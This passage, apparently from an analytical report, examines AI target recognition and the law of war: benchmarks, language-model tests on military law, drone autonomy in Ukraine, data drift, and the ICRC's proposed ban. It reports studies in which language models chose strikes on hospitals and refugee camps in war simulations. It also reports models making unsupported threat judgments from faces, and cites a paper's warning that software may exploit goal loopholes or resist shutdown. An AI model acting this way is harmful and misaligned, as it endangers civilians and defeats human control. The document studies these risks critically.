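Better imagery might have separated some of the homes from the labs, for instance by showing barrels or chemical waste, but not the second row from the third, because the difference between them is a payment. A classifier applying the American view would need financial intelligence about each compound. In the view of most states, the payment would not change the label, and even a perfect detector of drug labs would be finding civilian objects.

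## Published tests of machine recognition on military scenes

A recognition test can measure only what its labels describe. Six datasets in recent studies show what researchers label in practice. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) uses two, VisDrone and STORE. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga et al., 2026) uses a dataset of 18 vehicle types, and *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth et al., 2026) uses the KIIT-MiTA drone images. *AutoDetect* (2025), which is about attacks that corrupt training data, introduced MilCivVeh. *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) uses a set of weapon images.

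| Dataset | Contents | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| VisDrone | 10,209 images and 263 videos from drones over Chinese cities and suburbs | Ten, including pedestrian, car, van, truck and bus |
| STORE, as used in the 2026 study | 3,316 frames from 80 videos shot at sites in France and Norway | Person, vehicle |
| Public military vehicles | About 50 images per class | 18 types, such as the T-72 tank, the BMP-1 armoured carrier and "military truck" |
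| KIIT-MiTA | 1,700 drone images | Artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank, vehicle |
| MilCivVeh | 1,456 images | Civilian car, military truck, military tank |
| Weapon images | 15,251 images | Gun, heavy weapon, knife |

None of the six has a class for legal status. "Civilian car" comes closest in wording, but it describes how the car was built, and a car taking fighters to an ambush would keep the label. Some other classes nearly match a legal category. Tanks, artillery and military radars are military objectives by nature, so once a program recognises them, the main legal question left is which army owns them. Recognising a "vehicle", "person" or "gun" establishes almost nothing about its legal status.

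### Precision, recall and average precision

Precision is the share of a program's detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects that it finds.

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)  and  recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*),

where *TP* counts correct detections, *FP* false positives and *FN* missed objects. The troop-carrier classifier described earlier has a precision of 67% (90 of 135) and a recall of 90%. At its higher threshold, the figures are 89% and 70%.

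Each threshold gives a different precision and recall. Average precision (AP) averages the precision over all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes. A detector must also locate each object by drawing a box around it. The box counts as correct if it overlaps the annotator's box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, so two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, score 0.5. AP50 requires an overlap of at least 0.5, while the stricter AP50–95 averages the results for minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

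Precision and average precision (AP) both depend on the base rate, so scores from images full of soldiers will overstate a system's performance in a village with few of them.

### Finding people and vehicles

Only the partners in a European defence project have access to the STORE footage, so no public model can have trained on it, which makes it a fair test of public software. Liezenga and colleagues tested six versions of YOLO, a fast and widely used detector design, and two families of detector based on a newer design called DETR. They ran each one as its developers had released it, and again after further training on VisDrone's street scenes.

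The best detector reached an AP50 of 29.3%. Further training improved results on aerial footage but worsened them on ground footage. One DETR model's score rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on the aerial videos and fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on the ground videos. All the detectors did much better on people who filled a large part of the picture. No detector reached 10% on the stricter measure for objects that were filmed from the air and smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

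These figures are low partly because the scoring measured how closely a detector's box overlapped the target, and a detector sometimes found a tank but left the gun barrel outside its box. The aerial videos all came from France and the ground videos all from Norway, so the study cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location. More importantly, none of the detectors had been trained on the project's military footage. The study is good evidence that an army cannot simply download a detector and use it, but it does not show how well a detector trained on an army's own footage would perform.

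For the legal question, the choice of classes matters more than the scores. The footage includes T-72 tanks as well as ordinary cars and vans, and the researchers merged them all into "vehicle" so that they could test models trained on civilian images. They acknowledge that a human operator would have to judge the threat. Some of the models had learned finer classes, including "ambulance", which the researchers also converted to "vehicle", so a model that mistook a tank for an ambulance would count as correct.

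Alblas and colleagues tested finer distinctions. They took 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine and used a model that matches images to text to sort them by function, such as armoured personnel carrier or self-propelled artillery. The model had no special training for the task, though its original training data may have included the videos. Its accuracy depended on the quality of the video and was 81% on the first, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The researchers had already cut out each vehicle, so the model did not have to find it.

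Better software cannot recover details that a camera is too far away to record. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes public datasets in which a person on a beach may be as small as 2 to 20 pixels. It also describes Gorgon Stare, an American surveillance system that watched whole cities from 7 kilometres up, with each pixel covering about 15 centimetres of ground. From directly above, a person's shoulders would be three or four pixels wide, and a rifle barrel would be much narrower than one. Software could track that person for hours without being able to detect whether they were armed. A drone at 100 metres records far more detail, so a test result is informative only for similar distances and cameras.

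### What a score for "soldier" measures

Shuvo and colleagues trained a small YOLO detector separately on each of four versions of the KIIT-MiTA images. The results are averages over all seven classes, so they don't measure performance on soldiers alone.

| Version of the images | Precision | Recall | mAP50 | mAP50–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 0.732 | 0.671 | 0.603 | 0.374 |
| Thermal | 0.752 | 0.623 | 0.680 | 0.466 |
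| Night vision | 0.713 | 0.662 | 0.701 | 0.484 |
| Light fog and blur | 0.624 | 0.555 | 0.694 | 0.467 |

The study ranks night vision first and greyscale last, but its "thermal" and "night" pictures are ordinary daytime photographs that the researchers converted to greyscale and then recoloured, with an orange and purple palette for thermal and a green tint for night. A real thermal camera measures heat, so it can reveal a person in the dark or a recently used engine. The recoloured pictures contain no information that the greyscale ones lack, so the gap between 0.603 and 0.701 must have another cause, such as the adjusted contrast or chance differences between training runs. The ranking also depends on the measure, since greyscale has the best balance of precision and recall.

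Suppose a much better detector found soldiers with 95% precision and 95% recall. An area contains 100 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are medics, wounded or surrendering, and 40 fighters in ordinary clothes, who are also lawful targets. The detector marks 95 soldiers and, by mistake, 5 civilians. If it misses protected and unprotected soldiers equally often, 76 of the 95 soldiers may lawfully be attacked.

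| What the tester counts as correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Soldier" | 95 of 100 = 95% | 95 of 100 = 95% |
| "May be attacked" | 76 of 100 = 76% | 76 of 120 = 63% |

Both rows describe the same detector. Their values would be much closer in a war between uniformed armies with few wounded in view. Against an insurgent group without uniforms, the first row would be almost useless for predicting the second.

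### Measuring a gun

Carrying a weapon is the most obvious visual proxy for taking part in fighting, and programs can detect it well. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues (2025) tested gun detection for security cameras in public places. Their first model, trained on 400 images, mistook a phone and an infrared thermometer for guns. A newer detector, trained on 9,500 images, reached an mAP50 (a standard measure of detection accuracy) of 0.98 out of 1.

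The researchers then added a rule for threats. Software locates the person's hands, measures the distance from each hand to the centre of the gun, and reports a threat if the distance is less than, for example, half the width of the box around the gun. The 0.98 measures how well the detector finds guns, not how often the people holding them were dangerous. A police officer, a hunter and a soldier about to lay down his rifle would all satisfy the rule. The researchers leave distinguishing aggressors from victims to future work.

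The 0.98 score may be hard to reproduce on a street, even for gun detection alone. The researchers list only 50 of the 9,500 images as "benign", whereas most people on a street are unarmed and many are holding phones. To estimate false alarms, a test would need thousands of pictures of people holding tools, umbrellas and cameras.

### Models that read images and text

A detector assigns classes from a fixed list. Newer models accept a picture with a written question, so a tester could ask whether the person shown is taking part in hostilities and allow "cannot tell" as an answer. No published test appears to do this, but two from autumn 2026 use similar methods.

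*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on the faces of 1,505 adults, with questions about hiring, law enforcement and healthcare. Some questions supplied the relevant facts. Others asked for something a face cannot reveal, such as whether the person was a security threat, and the correct answer was "Cannot tell". The share of correct answers ranged from 93.8% for the best model to 21.9% for the worst, Llama-3.2-Vision, which gave an unsupported answer to 99% of the questions that a face could not settle. The best model was fairly small, with nine billion parameters, so guessing from appearance is an avoidable fault in such systems. GPT-5.2 scored 77.1% overall but gave unsupported answers 6.9% of the time, so many of its errors were probably on questions where it had enough information to answer.

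*A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) covers battlefield first aid, with 431 questions that models should answer and 150 that they should refuse. The researchers swapped the pictures for ones showing a different treatment to check whether the models were using them. Four of the five models dropped to between 4% and 14% accuracy, below the 20% expected from guessing, so they had been relying on the pictures. The fifth still got 33% right. On questions with several video frames, four models lost 8 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when they saw only the first frame. A test of participation in hostilities would need the same checks, because a model might guess "fighter" from the wording of the question, and conduct often becomes clear only over time.

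### Legal questions asked in words

The US military used language models to identify and prioritise targets in its 2026 war with Iran, according to Opinio Juris. The same article points out that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. Academic researchers have begun to write tests in these areas.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%, and the weakest model scored 81.1%. Newer models already existed when the study appeared, so current ones may well do better. But the questions include facts that a weapon would have to discover. In one, "your unit identifies hostile intent" and the model only has to choose the rule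 on how much force to use. Another is about a senior officer's financial disclosure. Several people checked a sample of the questions, and the researchers removed those on which the checkers disagreed. This makes the scoring cleaner but leaves out cases where the law is disputed.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used longer problems based on 136 conflicts since 1945. The models recommended a course of action, and AI judges scored it against checklists written by three experts in military law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the situations where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. The small models, which could run on a laptop, complied in 31% to 38.5%. Compressing one of them to save memory reduced its score from 31% to 7.5%. These low scores matter for a drone that loses its radio link and has to rely on its onboard computer,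 though small models are improving too.

All nine models made better decisions in wars between states than in insurgencies. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.93 in wars between states and 0.81 in insurgencies. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of identifying combatants, but their score also covers timing, the allocation of forces and the protection of one's own troops. Three of the models also served as the judges, which could have favoured those models, although checklists limited the judges' discretion. Attacks that failed to distinguish civilians made up 19% of the violations, half as many as attacks that used disproportionate force.

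A model that can state the rule may still choose an unlawful target. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, it chose up to three actions for each country from a list of 30, which included strikes on military airbases, power stations, hospitals and refugee camps.

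| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also assigned each strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These results are evidence that the models sometimes chose to attack targets explicitly listed as hospitals or refugee camps, but they don't measure recognition, because no model had to work out what a building was. Even a perfect classifier would not have stopped such a model from choosing targets it should have spared.

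The frequency of the strikes is also hard to interpret. In each simulation, six countries can each take three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in less than 2% of the available slots. But half the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The dual-use strikes were not necessarily unlawful. All three models are now old, so their scores should not be used to predict how a current model would behave.

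### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give a program the data a weapon's sensors would record and require it to classify whether the law allows an attack. The test's designers would need clips for which someone had independently established the facts, including those not visible in the footage. They would also have to state which rules the labels follow, since the same person can be classified differently under the US manual and the ICRC's Guidance. The program would need the option to answer "cannot tell", since that would often be correct.

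Several lawyers should label each clip separately, and the results should include how often they disagreed. Simple agreement can mislead because people agree partly by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If two lawyers each mark 30% of the clips as lawful targets and agree on 80% of all clips, chance alone would produce 58% agreement, and κ is only 0.52. Discarding the disputed clips would hide this. If lawyers split on 300 of 1,000 clips and a program gets 95% of the other 700 right, its 95% does not apply to nearly a third of the situations in the test.

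Judging the program's error rate would also require a human error rate for comparison. Drinkall acknowledges having none, and Johns and colleagues give no scores for soldiers or lawyers answering their questions. Wartime records like those of the Haymaker campaign are a poor substitute, because mistakes can be recorded as successes.

One group of soldiers could judge the clips in ten seconds and another in ten minutes with more information, as in the suggested test of Lavender's officers. Suppose the program wrongly marks 12% of protected people, the hurried soldiers 15% and the careful ones 4%. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the program as better than hurried humans, while a critic could point out that its error rate is three times that of careful ones. Telling 12% from 15% reliably would take about 2,000 independent judgements of protected people from the program and as many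 from the hurried soldiers, far more than the 136 scenarios in Li and colleagues' test. The soldiers would also know that nobody could die from their answers, so the test might not show how fear affects their judgement.

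## Ukraine and changes on the battlefield after training

Published tests score a classifier on a fixed set of images, but the battlefield keeps changing after developers collect their images. In Ukraine, both armies have changed their vehicles and methods of attack within months, while putting machine recognition on thousands of drones. A classifier that passed its test in spring may be wrong by autumn, even if its software hasn't changed.

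### Four kinds of change

Let *x* be the sensor reading and *y* the correct label, 1 if the law allows an attack and 0 if it does not. Training gives the classifier an estimate of P(*y* | *x*), the probability that something with the reading *x* is a lawful target. Four things can change after training.

| What changes | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | P(*x*) | Snow falls, or a new type of vehicle reaches the front |
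| The share of targets | P(*y*) | A brigade withdraws, leaving mostly civilian traffic on a road |
| What the same inputs indicate | P(*y* \| *x*) | Soldiers start riding motorcycles, which only civilians used before |
| The rule that defines *y* | A new *y* replaces the old one | A state revises its view of who may be attacked |

If only P(*x*) changes, the right answer for each picture stays the same, but the classifier may miss a tank in snow because it has seen too few snowy pictures. A change in P(*y* | *x*), called concept drift, can make the classifier wrong even when it recognises every object correctly. The rule can also change while the battlefield stays the same. When the US Defense Department adopted its presumption of civilian status in 2023, annotators following the manual would have had to review every doubtful case again.

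Suppose an army identifies enemy fighters using a detector that finds rifles perfectly. In one district, 1,000 people carry rifles. Of these, 900 belong to the enemy force, and the other 100 are hunters, guards and farmers whom the law protects. In another district, the same number carry rifles, but only 300 belong to the enemy force. The army would wrongly identify 100 people as enemy fighters in the first district and 700 in the second, even though the images look the same and the detector is equally accurate in both.

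Bayes' rule shows where such a difference can come from:

P(*y* | *x*) / P(not *y* | *x*) = [P(*x* | *y*) / P(*x* | not *y*)] × [P(*y*) / P(not *y*)].

In the first district, the odds that an armed person is an enemy are 9 to 1. If two-thirds of the fighters left and nothing else changed, the last factor would fall by two-thirds and the odds would fall to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. For the probability to fall to 30%, civilians would also have to become seven times as likely to carry a rifle, perhaps because they feared looters. An army that knows how many fighters have left can use this formula to correct for their departure without retraining anything, but it has to find out who is carrying rifles before it can correct for the change among civilians.

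### Machine recognition in use in Ukraine

Most of the recognition software in Ukraine steers a drone towards something a person has already picked. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes the usual method, "last-mile targeting". The pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it after jamming cuts the link. One Ukrainian company sells a module that does this for about $70. Its founder says that, in preliminary results from one brigade, the share of drones reaching their targets rose from 20% to 80%. These figures don't measure whether the pilots chose lawful targets.

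The technique has spread quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine put it on short-range drones on a large scale in 2025, and in 2026 on "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. The CSIS think-tank report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* counts about 2,200 launches of Russia's cheap Molniya-2 drone in September 2025 alone. The standard Molniya follows contrast and movement in the picture and does not classify what it follows.

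Lock-on guidance does not sort targets into categories, so concept drift cannot make it misclassify them. The risk lies in the pilot's judgement, although the software can still lose the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

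Weapons that select their own targets are rarer, and the best evidence of them comes from wreckage. CSIS describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses an older version of the YOLO detector to search for targets and choose among them. In May 2025 a group of seven reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous selection by the group, but an operator may have redirected them, since V2Us recovered in June and July still contained modems. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, which is much stronger evidence that nobody was choosing their targets in flight.

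The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 carried different software from the standard model. Its computer was not encrypted, and *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) cites Ukrainian officials who said the code listed the kinds of object the drone was built to attack, including propane tanks. Operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software chose the exact target, most likely the tanks. This partly settles whether the drone selected its own target. The account of the code comes from one side in the war, though Nvidia confirmed that the computer was its product.

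A Ukrainian drone expert also told Kramer that the developers had trained the software in virtual reality. If so, P(*x*) had already changed by the drone's first flight, because real streets differ from simulated ones.

Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones, but its government says people must decide on every strike. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls the present stage "task-level autonomy".

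Some newer uses are hard to classify as autonomous weapons or not. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* quotes a soldier who can set an approximate waypoint several kilometres away and let the drone home in once its camera has found the target. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), a Ukrainian ministry describes drones whose onboard systems take over "navigation and targeting" inside a designated grid. "Targeting" might mean that the drone finds an object people chose beforehand or that it chooses one on arrival, and only the second would make it an autonomous weapon.

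A person may also approve a target without being able to judge it. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Ukrainian user of such software praises it for drawing a box around a target a kilometre away that the user might not see. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

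### Vehicles that no longer mean what they did

Russian assault troops have often travelled on motorcycles and in ordinary cars since 2024. Drone developers have noticed, and the software that The Gaze describes recognises vehicle types including cars, trucks and motorcycles. A classifier trained on earlier footage, in which soldiers rode in armoured carriers, would have learned that a motorcycle is probably civilian, whereas one trained on recent assaults would learn that it is probably military.

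A weapon retrained to treat motorcycles as military vehicles can be more dangerous than one that was not. Suppose 90% of motorcycles within a few kilometres of the front carry soldiers, but only 5% do 100 kilometres back. A weapon that attacked every motorcycle would be wrong 10% of the time near the front and 95% of the time in the rear. The same problem applies to vans and cars, and longer-range drones now reach areas where many more of the drivers are civilians. With lock-on guidance, a pilot who knows the area can allow for this, but software can do so only if its developers have given it location data as well as images.

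Strikes can cause drift. In late July 2025, Ukrainian soldiers near Pokrovsk said that Russian drones were hitting two or three of their vehicles a day on one highway, forcing troops to carry supplies on foot, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction*. If 80 of 100 vehicles on such a road were military and 60 of those stopped using it, 20 military and 20 civilian vehicles would remain, and the civilian share would rise from 20% to 50%. Civilians might also abandon the road, which would reduce the effect. Meanwhile, a person walking with a heavy pack would be more likely to be a soldier than before, though many displaced civilians carry heavy packs too.

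Other changes affect a model's inputs more than their legal meaning. Ukraine's army received many Western vehicles after 2022, and CSIS infers from reported upgrades to the Lancet that its developers retrained it on pictures that included Western vehicles. Crews on both sides have also fitted improvised armour to their vehicles, some of which now look little like the factory versions. A tank covered in sheet metal is still a military objective. But if developers retrain a model on pictures of such tanks without adding enough pictures of tractors, sheds and building machinery, it may learn to associate sheet metal with tanks.

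Captured equipment looks the same after it changes hands. Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, and both have put captured ones into service. A tank is military whoever drives it, so misidentifying one mainly endangers the attacker's own troops. A captured van creates more risk for civilians if the same model is still common on local roads. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on the cheap cameras common in Ukraine could distinguish a tank from a person, but that distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, was still an unsolved problem. She said this about a year ago, and recognition has improved since. But even better software could not identify a van's owner if military and civilian vans look identical on camera.

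No published study appears to measure how much any of these changes has reduced the accuracy of a weapon in use. The changes are well documented and could plausibly affect classifiers, but that is weaker evidence than a record of classification errors.

### Why an army may not notice

Engineers can monitor P(*x*) without knowing any correct answers, by checking whether new pictures resemble the training pictures. In the rifle example, this check would show no change. The detector would also report 1,000 matches in each district, with the same scores. The army could discover the drift only by finding out who some of those people were and using that to label the new pictures correctly.

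Pilots provide some of this information when they choose targets and skip vehicles that look civilian. Their choices supply imperfect labels every day. A drone that selects its own targets doesn't provide these labels. A V2U without a modem also sends back no pictures, so its users cannot monitor even P(*x*) unless other drones film the same area.

A strike seldom shows whether the weapon classified its target correctly. An exploding drone destroys its own camera, and footage from a second drone may show that a van burned without showing who drove it. The wreck often lies in territory the attacker does not control. Strikes also provide no information about the people and vehicles the weapon ignored, so missed targets are even harder to count than wrongful matches.

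Detecting a large drift would take few good labels. If investigators identified ten of the people struck, they would expect about nine enemies in the first district and three in the second. Finding five or fewer would be a strong warning, because that would happen only about once in 600 samples if the true share were still 90%. But if the weapon strikes ten armed people a day and investigators can identify only one in 50, collecting ten labels would take 50 days. By then, the weapon would have made 500 strikes in the second district, about 350 of them wrongful. Reliably detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would take about 250 labels, which would take more than three years to collect.

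Wrong labels can hide the drift completely. If the army recorded 600 of the 700 civilians as enemies because nobody had identified them, as the US military did with unidentified men in Afghanistan, its records would show 900 correct matches out of 1,000, the same as in the first district.

More footage helps with only part of this. An interview in International Policy Digest puts Ukraine's output of front-line footage at an estimated two million hours. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that an American start-up, Enabled Intelligence, has assembled 500,000 hours to train targeting software. Sizov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, adds that the start-up has already labelled its collection, which includes types of vehicle in varied weather and terrain. That should make a classifier better at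 recognising a van in fog, but it would not teach the classifier who was in the van unless someone had found out. Older footage may also show motorcycles from before soldiers began riding them.

### Short missions, retraining and review

A short mission limits what can change between launch and strike, such as a hotel's use or a soldier's decision to surrender. It does little about drift, which builds up from the day the developers gathered their data. If a drone's labels are six months old at launch, keeping its flight to 30 minutes does not make them more current. Limiting the mission to a small area helps more, but only if someone has recently checked what the target profile indicates there. In the rifle example, confining the weapon to the second district would not make any of the 700 civilians safer.

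Retraining can bring an outdated model up to date. CSIS describes Mushtra-E, a Russian system for military drones that automatically takes in new images, checks them, retrains the recognition software and sends it back to the drones. A version for units in the field accepts only data from the user's own aircraft, which protects against images planted by an enemy but not against the user's own wrong labels. CSIS gives no accuracy figures for it. By August 2025, industry observers thought its developer was heading for bankruptcy. Retraining can also make a model worse at something else, as Liezenga and colleagues found with aerial and ground footage.

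Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but it does not specify how much retraining turns an old weapon into a new one. Hughes, a law researcher at Lancaster University, argued around 2019 that deep learning makes this review harder, because people can barely understand how the software reaches its decisions and it may appear to work when it does not. He also thought that methods for adapting a model to a new environment worked only on simple data and were unsuitable for constantly changing wars. That judgement now looks wrong, since developers routinely adapt detectors to new kinds of imagery. His concern that faulty software may appear to work holds up better, because the rifle detector would look faultless to a reviewer in either district.

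An army therefore has to choose between a frozen model, which goes out of date, and an updated one, whose latest version may contain errors that nobody has checked for. Suppose 5% of a fresh model's matches are wrongful, and drift adds one percentage point for every week since the developers collected the data. Suppose also that a faulty update makes half of all matches wrongful for four weeks before anyone finds the fault.

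| Policy | Average share of wrongful matches | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| No updates for a year | 31% | 57% |
| Update every ten weeks, after a three-week review | 13% | 18% |
| Update every four weeks, after a one-week review | 8% | 10% |
| Update weekly without review, one update in 20 faulty | 14% | 50% |
| Update weekly without review, one update in 100 faulty | 7% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, and the two reviewed policies assume that the review catches every fault. Still, the comparison suggests that armies would gain more by speeding up reviews than by skipping them. Weekly updates without review do slightly better on average when faults are very rare, but a single fault can do great harm before anyone finds it. The army would also need good labels to know how rare its faults were.

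A one-week legal review of an update is plausible if lawyers do most of the work beforehand. They could approve the target classes, the permitted areas and the test results that any version must achieve. Engineers would then run the same tests on every update, and lawyers would do a full review only if the classes, sensors or intended use changed. The tests would have to include recent cases with independently established facts. Otherwise, updates could keep passing because they perform well in last year's battlefield conditions, even if they perform badly in current ones.

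The case for banning learning during a mission, which the Geneva drafts also address, is stronger. The weapon receives no correct labels in flight, so it could learn only from its own predictions, and nobody would have reviewed the version that carried out the strike. A ban would also sacrifice little for drones that fly for less than an hour and then explode, because anything they learned would be lost. It should still allow adjustments, such as correcting for a dark picture, that do not change what the weapon classifies as a target. A ban would keep the reviewed model in place during the flight, but it would not correct any drift the model already has.

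### Regulating the algorithm or its results

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) criticise a September 2024 draft from the Geneva negotiations that, in their account, relied on rigorous testing before deployment. They argue that the promised precision of autonomous weapons depends on sorting potential targets into categories, and that drift makes this sorting less accurate as the world moves away from the training data, for example when new uniforms appear or legal definitions change. They also warn of other dangers, such as software that exploits loopholes in its goals or resists being switched off, and conclude that people "can't reliably control" these weapons. They want states to regulate the classification algorithm rather than the weapon's outcomes.

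The paper is right about testing before deployment. A single test cannot show how a weapon will perform after soldiers have changed their vehicles, and there are several examples of such changes in Ukraine. The paper's broader conclusion needs more evidence, because it reports no experiments or measured loss of accuracy and its battlefield scenarios are invented. It also groups models that stay fixed while conditions change with systems that change themselves, though the two problems need different remedies. Operators cannot recall a V2U drone in flight because it has no radio, not because its software resists the command. Drift also varies greatly between targets. The signal of a working air-defence radar indicates much the same thing from month to month, while what a motorcycle indicates can change within a season.

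The rifle example shows a problem with their proposal to regulate the algorithm instead of its results. The same algorithm misclassifies 10% of the people it marks in one district and 70% in the other, so an inspector who examined only the software would have no reason to approve it for one district and forbid it in the other. A useful rule would also need to cover where and when the army may use the weapon, how old its labels may be, and who investigates the strikes.

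Colijn and Podar could reply that results come too late, since collecting ten labels took 50 days and about 350 wrongful strikes in the example above. That is a good reason to require evidence before the army activates the weapon in a new district. A rule could require the army to show, from recent investigations there, what share of the people carrying rifles were enemy fighters, and to renew that evidence every few weeks. In many districts the army would have no such evidence and so could not use the weapon.

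## The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people

Requiring fresh evidence for each new district would still leave an army to judge whether its own evidence was good enough. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a simpler rule, a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, wherever an army uses them and however good their software is. Its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, stresses that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. The treaty would also ban those whose effects the user cannot predict, and would limit the rest by target, area, duration and scale.

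In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording for the ban, which would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any others whose target profile represents a person. The Geneva draft contains no such ban, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) lists it among the issues negotiators still need to address. Treaty negotiations have not begun, because the CCW's review conference in November 2026 did not agree to open them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

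### The argument in six steps

The legal case for the ban is in the ICRC position paper, whose current version appeared online in March 2026. It runs as follows:

1. Humans must judge whether an attack is lawful. Machines can do technical tasks, but people remain accountable for the judgement.
2. With an autonomous weapon, the last human judgement comes when someone activates it.
3. That person does not know who or what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. They must therefore ensure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, taking account of reasonably foreseeable changes.
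4. This is possible only if the legal status of the targets is likely to stay the same between activation and strike.
5. People are not such targets, because their status can change within seconds and depends on context that a general target profile cannot capture.
6. States should therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The first two steps are fairly secure. The third depends on what counts as an attack and as foreseeable, and the fifth depends on the claim about context. There is also a gap before the last step. The ICRC says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which targeting people with these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, but many risky weapons are legal.

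### When an attack begins

The ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, rather than when the weapon finds a target, because the law requires a human assessment and nobody can make one after activation. It also cites a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood defends autonomous weapons but takes a view of timing similar to the ICRC's. Wood argues that the attacker's last act is to deploy the weapon, because a weapon is not an agent and only executes a process. Their main disagreement is over how to count attacks. The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and strikes a person as a separate attack, whereas Wood counts sending a drone into an enemy headquarters as one attack on one military objective.

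Wood's main example is a command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would identify the soldiers by their uniforms, but would also mistake a few cleaners' mops for rifles and kill three to five civilians. Wood supposes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. Wood considers the drone's civilian victims incidental casualties, like the bomb's, and argues that the attacker must choose the drone because it would kill fewer of them. On the ICRC's view, the drone attacks a civilian whenever it shoots a cleaner, and the commander knew this would happen.

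Wood's example is powerful because a ban might leave the army with only the bomb, but it depends on the building being a military objective. If an army could call a whole town one objective, it could count every civilian its drones mistook for a fighter as incidental harm. The law already forbids bombarding separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. Wood's drone also kills every soldier in the building, which is hard to reconcile with Wood's view that a weapon guaranteed to leave no survivors would be unlawful.

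### How certain the user must be

A literal duty to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" are lawful would rule out almost every weapon. If each strike has a 1% chance of hitting a protected person or object, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 18% over 20 strikes and 63% over 100. Even a radar-hunting drone could not guarantee that it would make no wrongful strikes. The ICRC does not seem to intend such a strict duty, since it asks users to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", though it does not specify what degree is reasonable.

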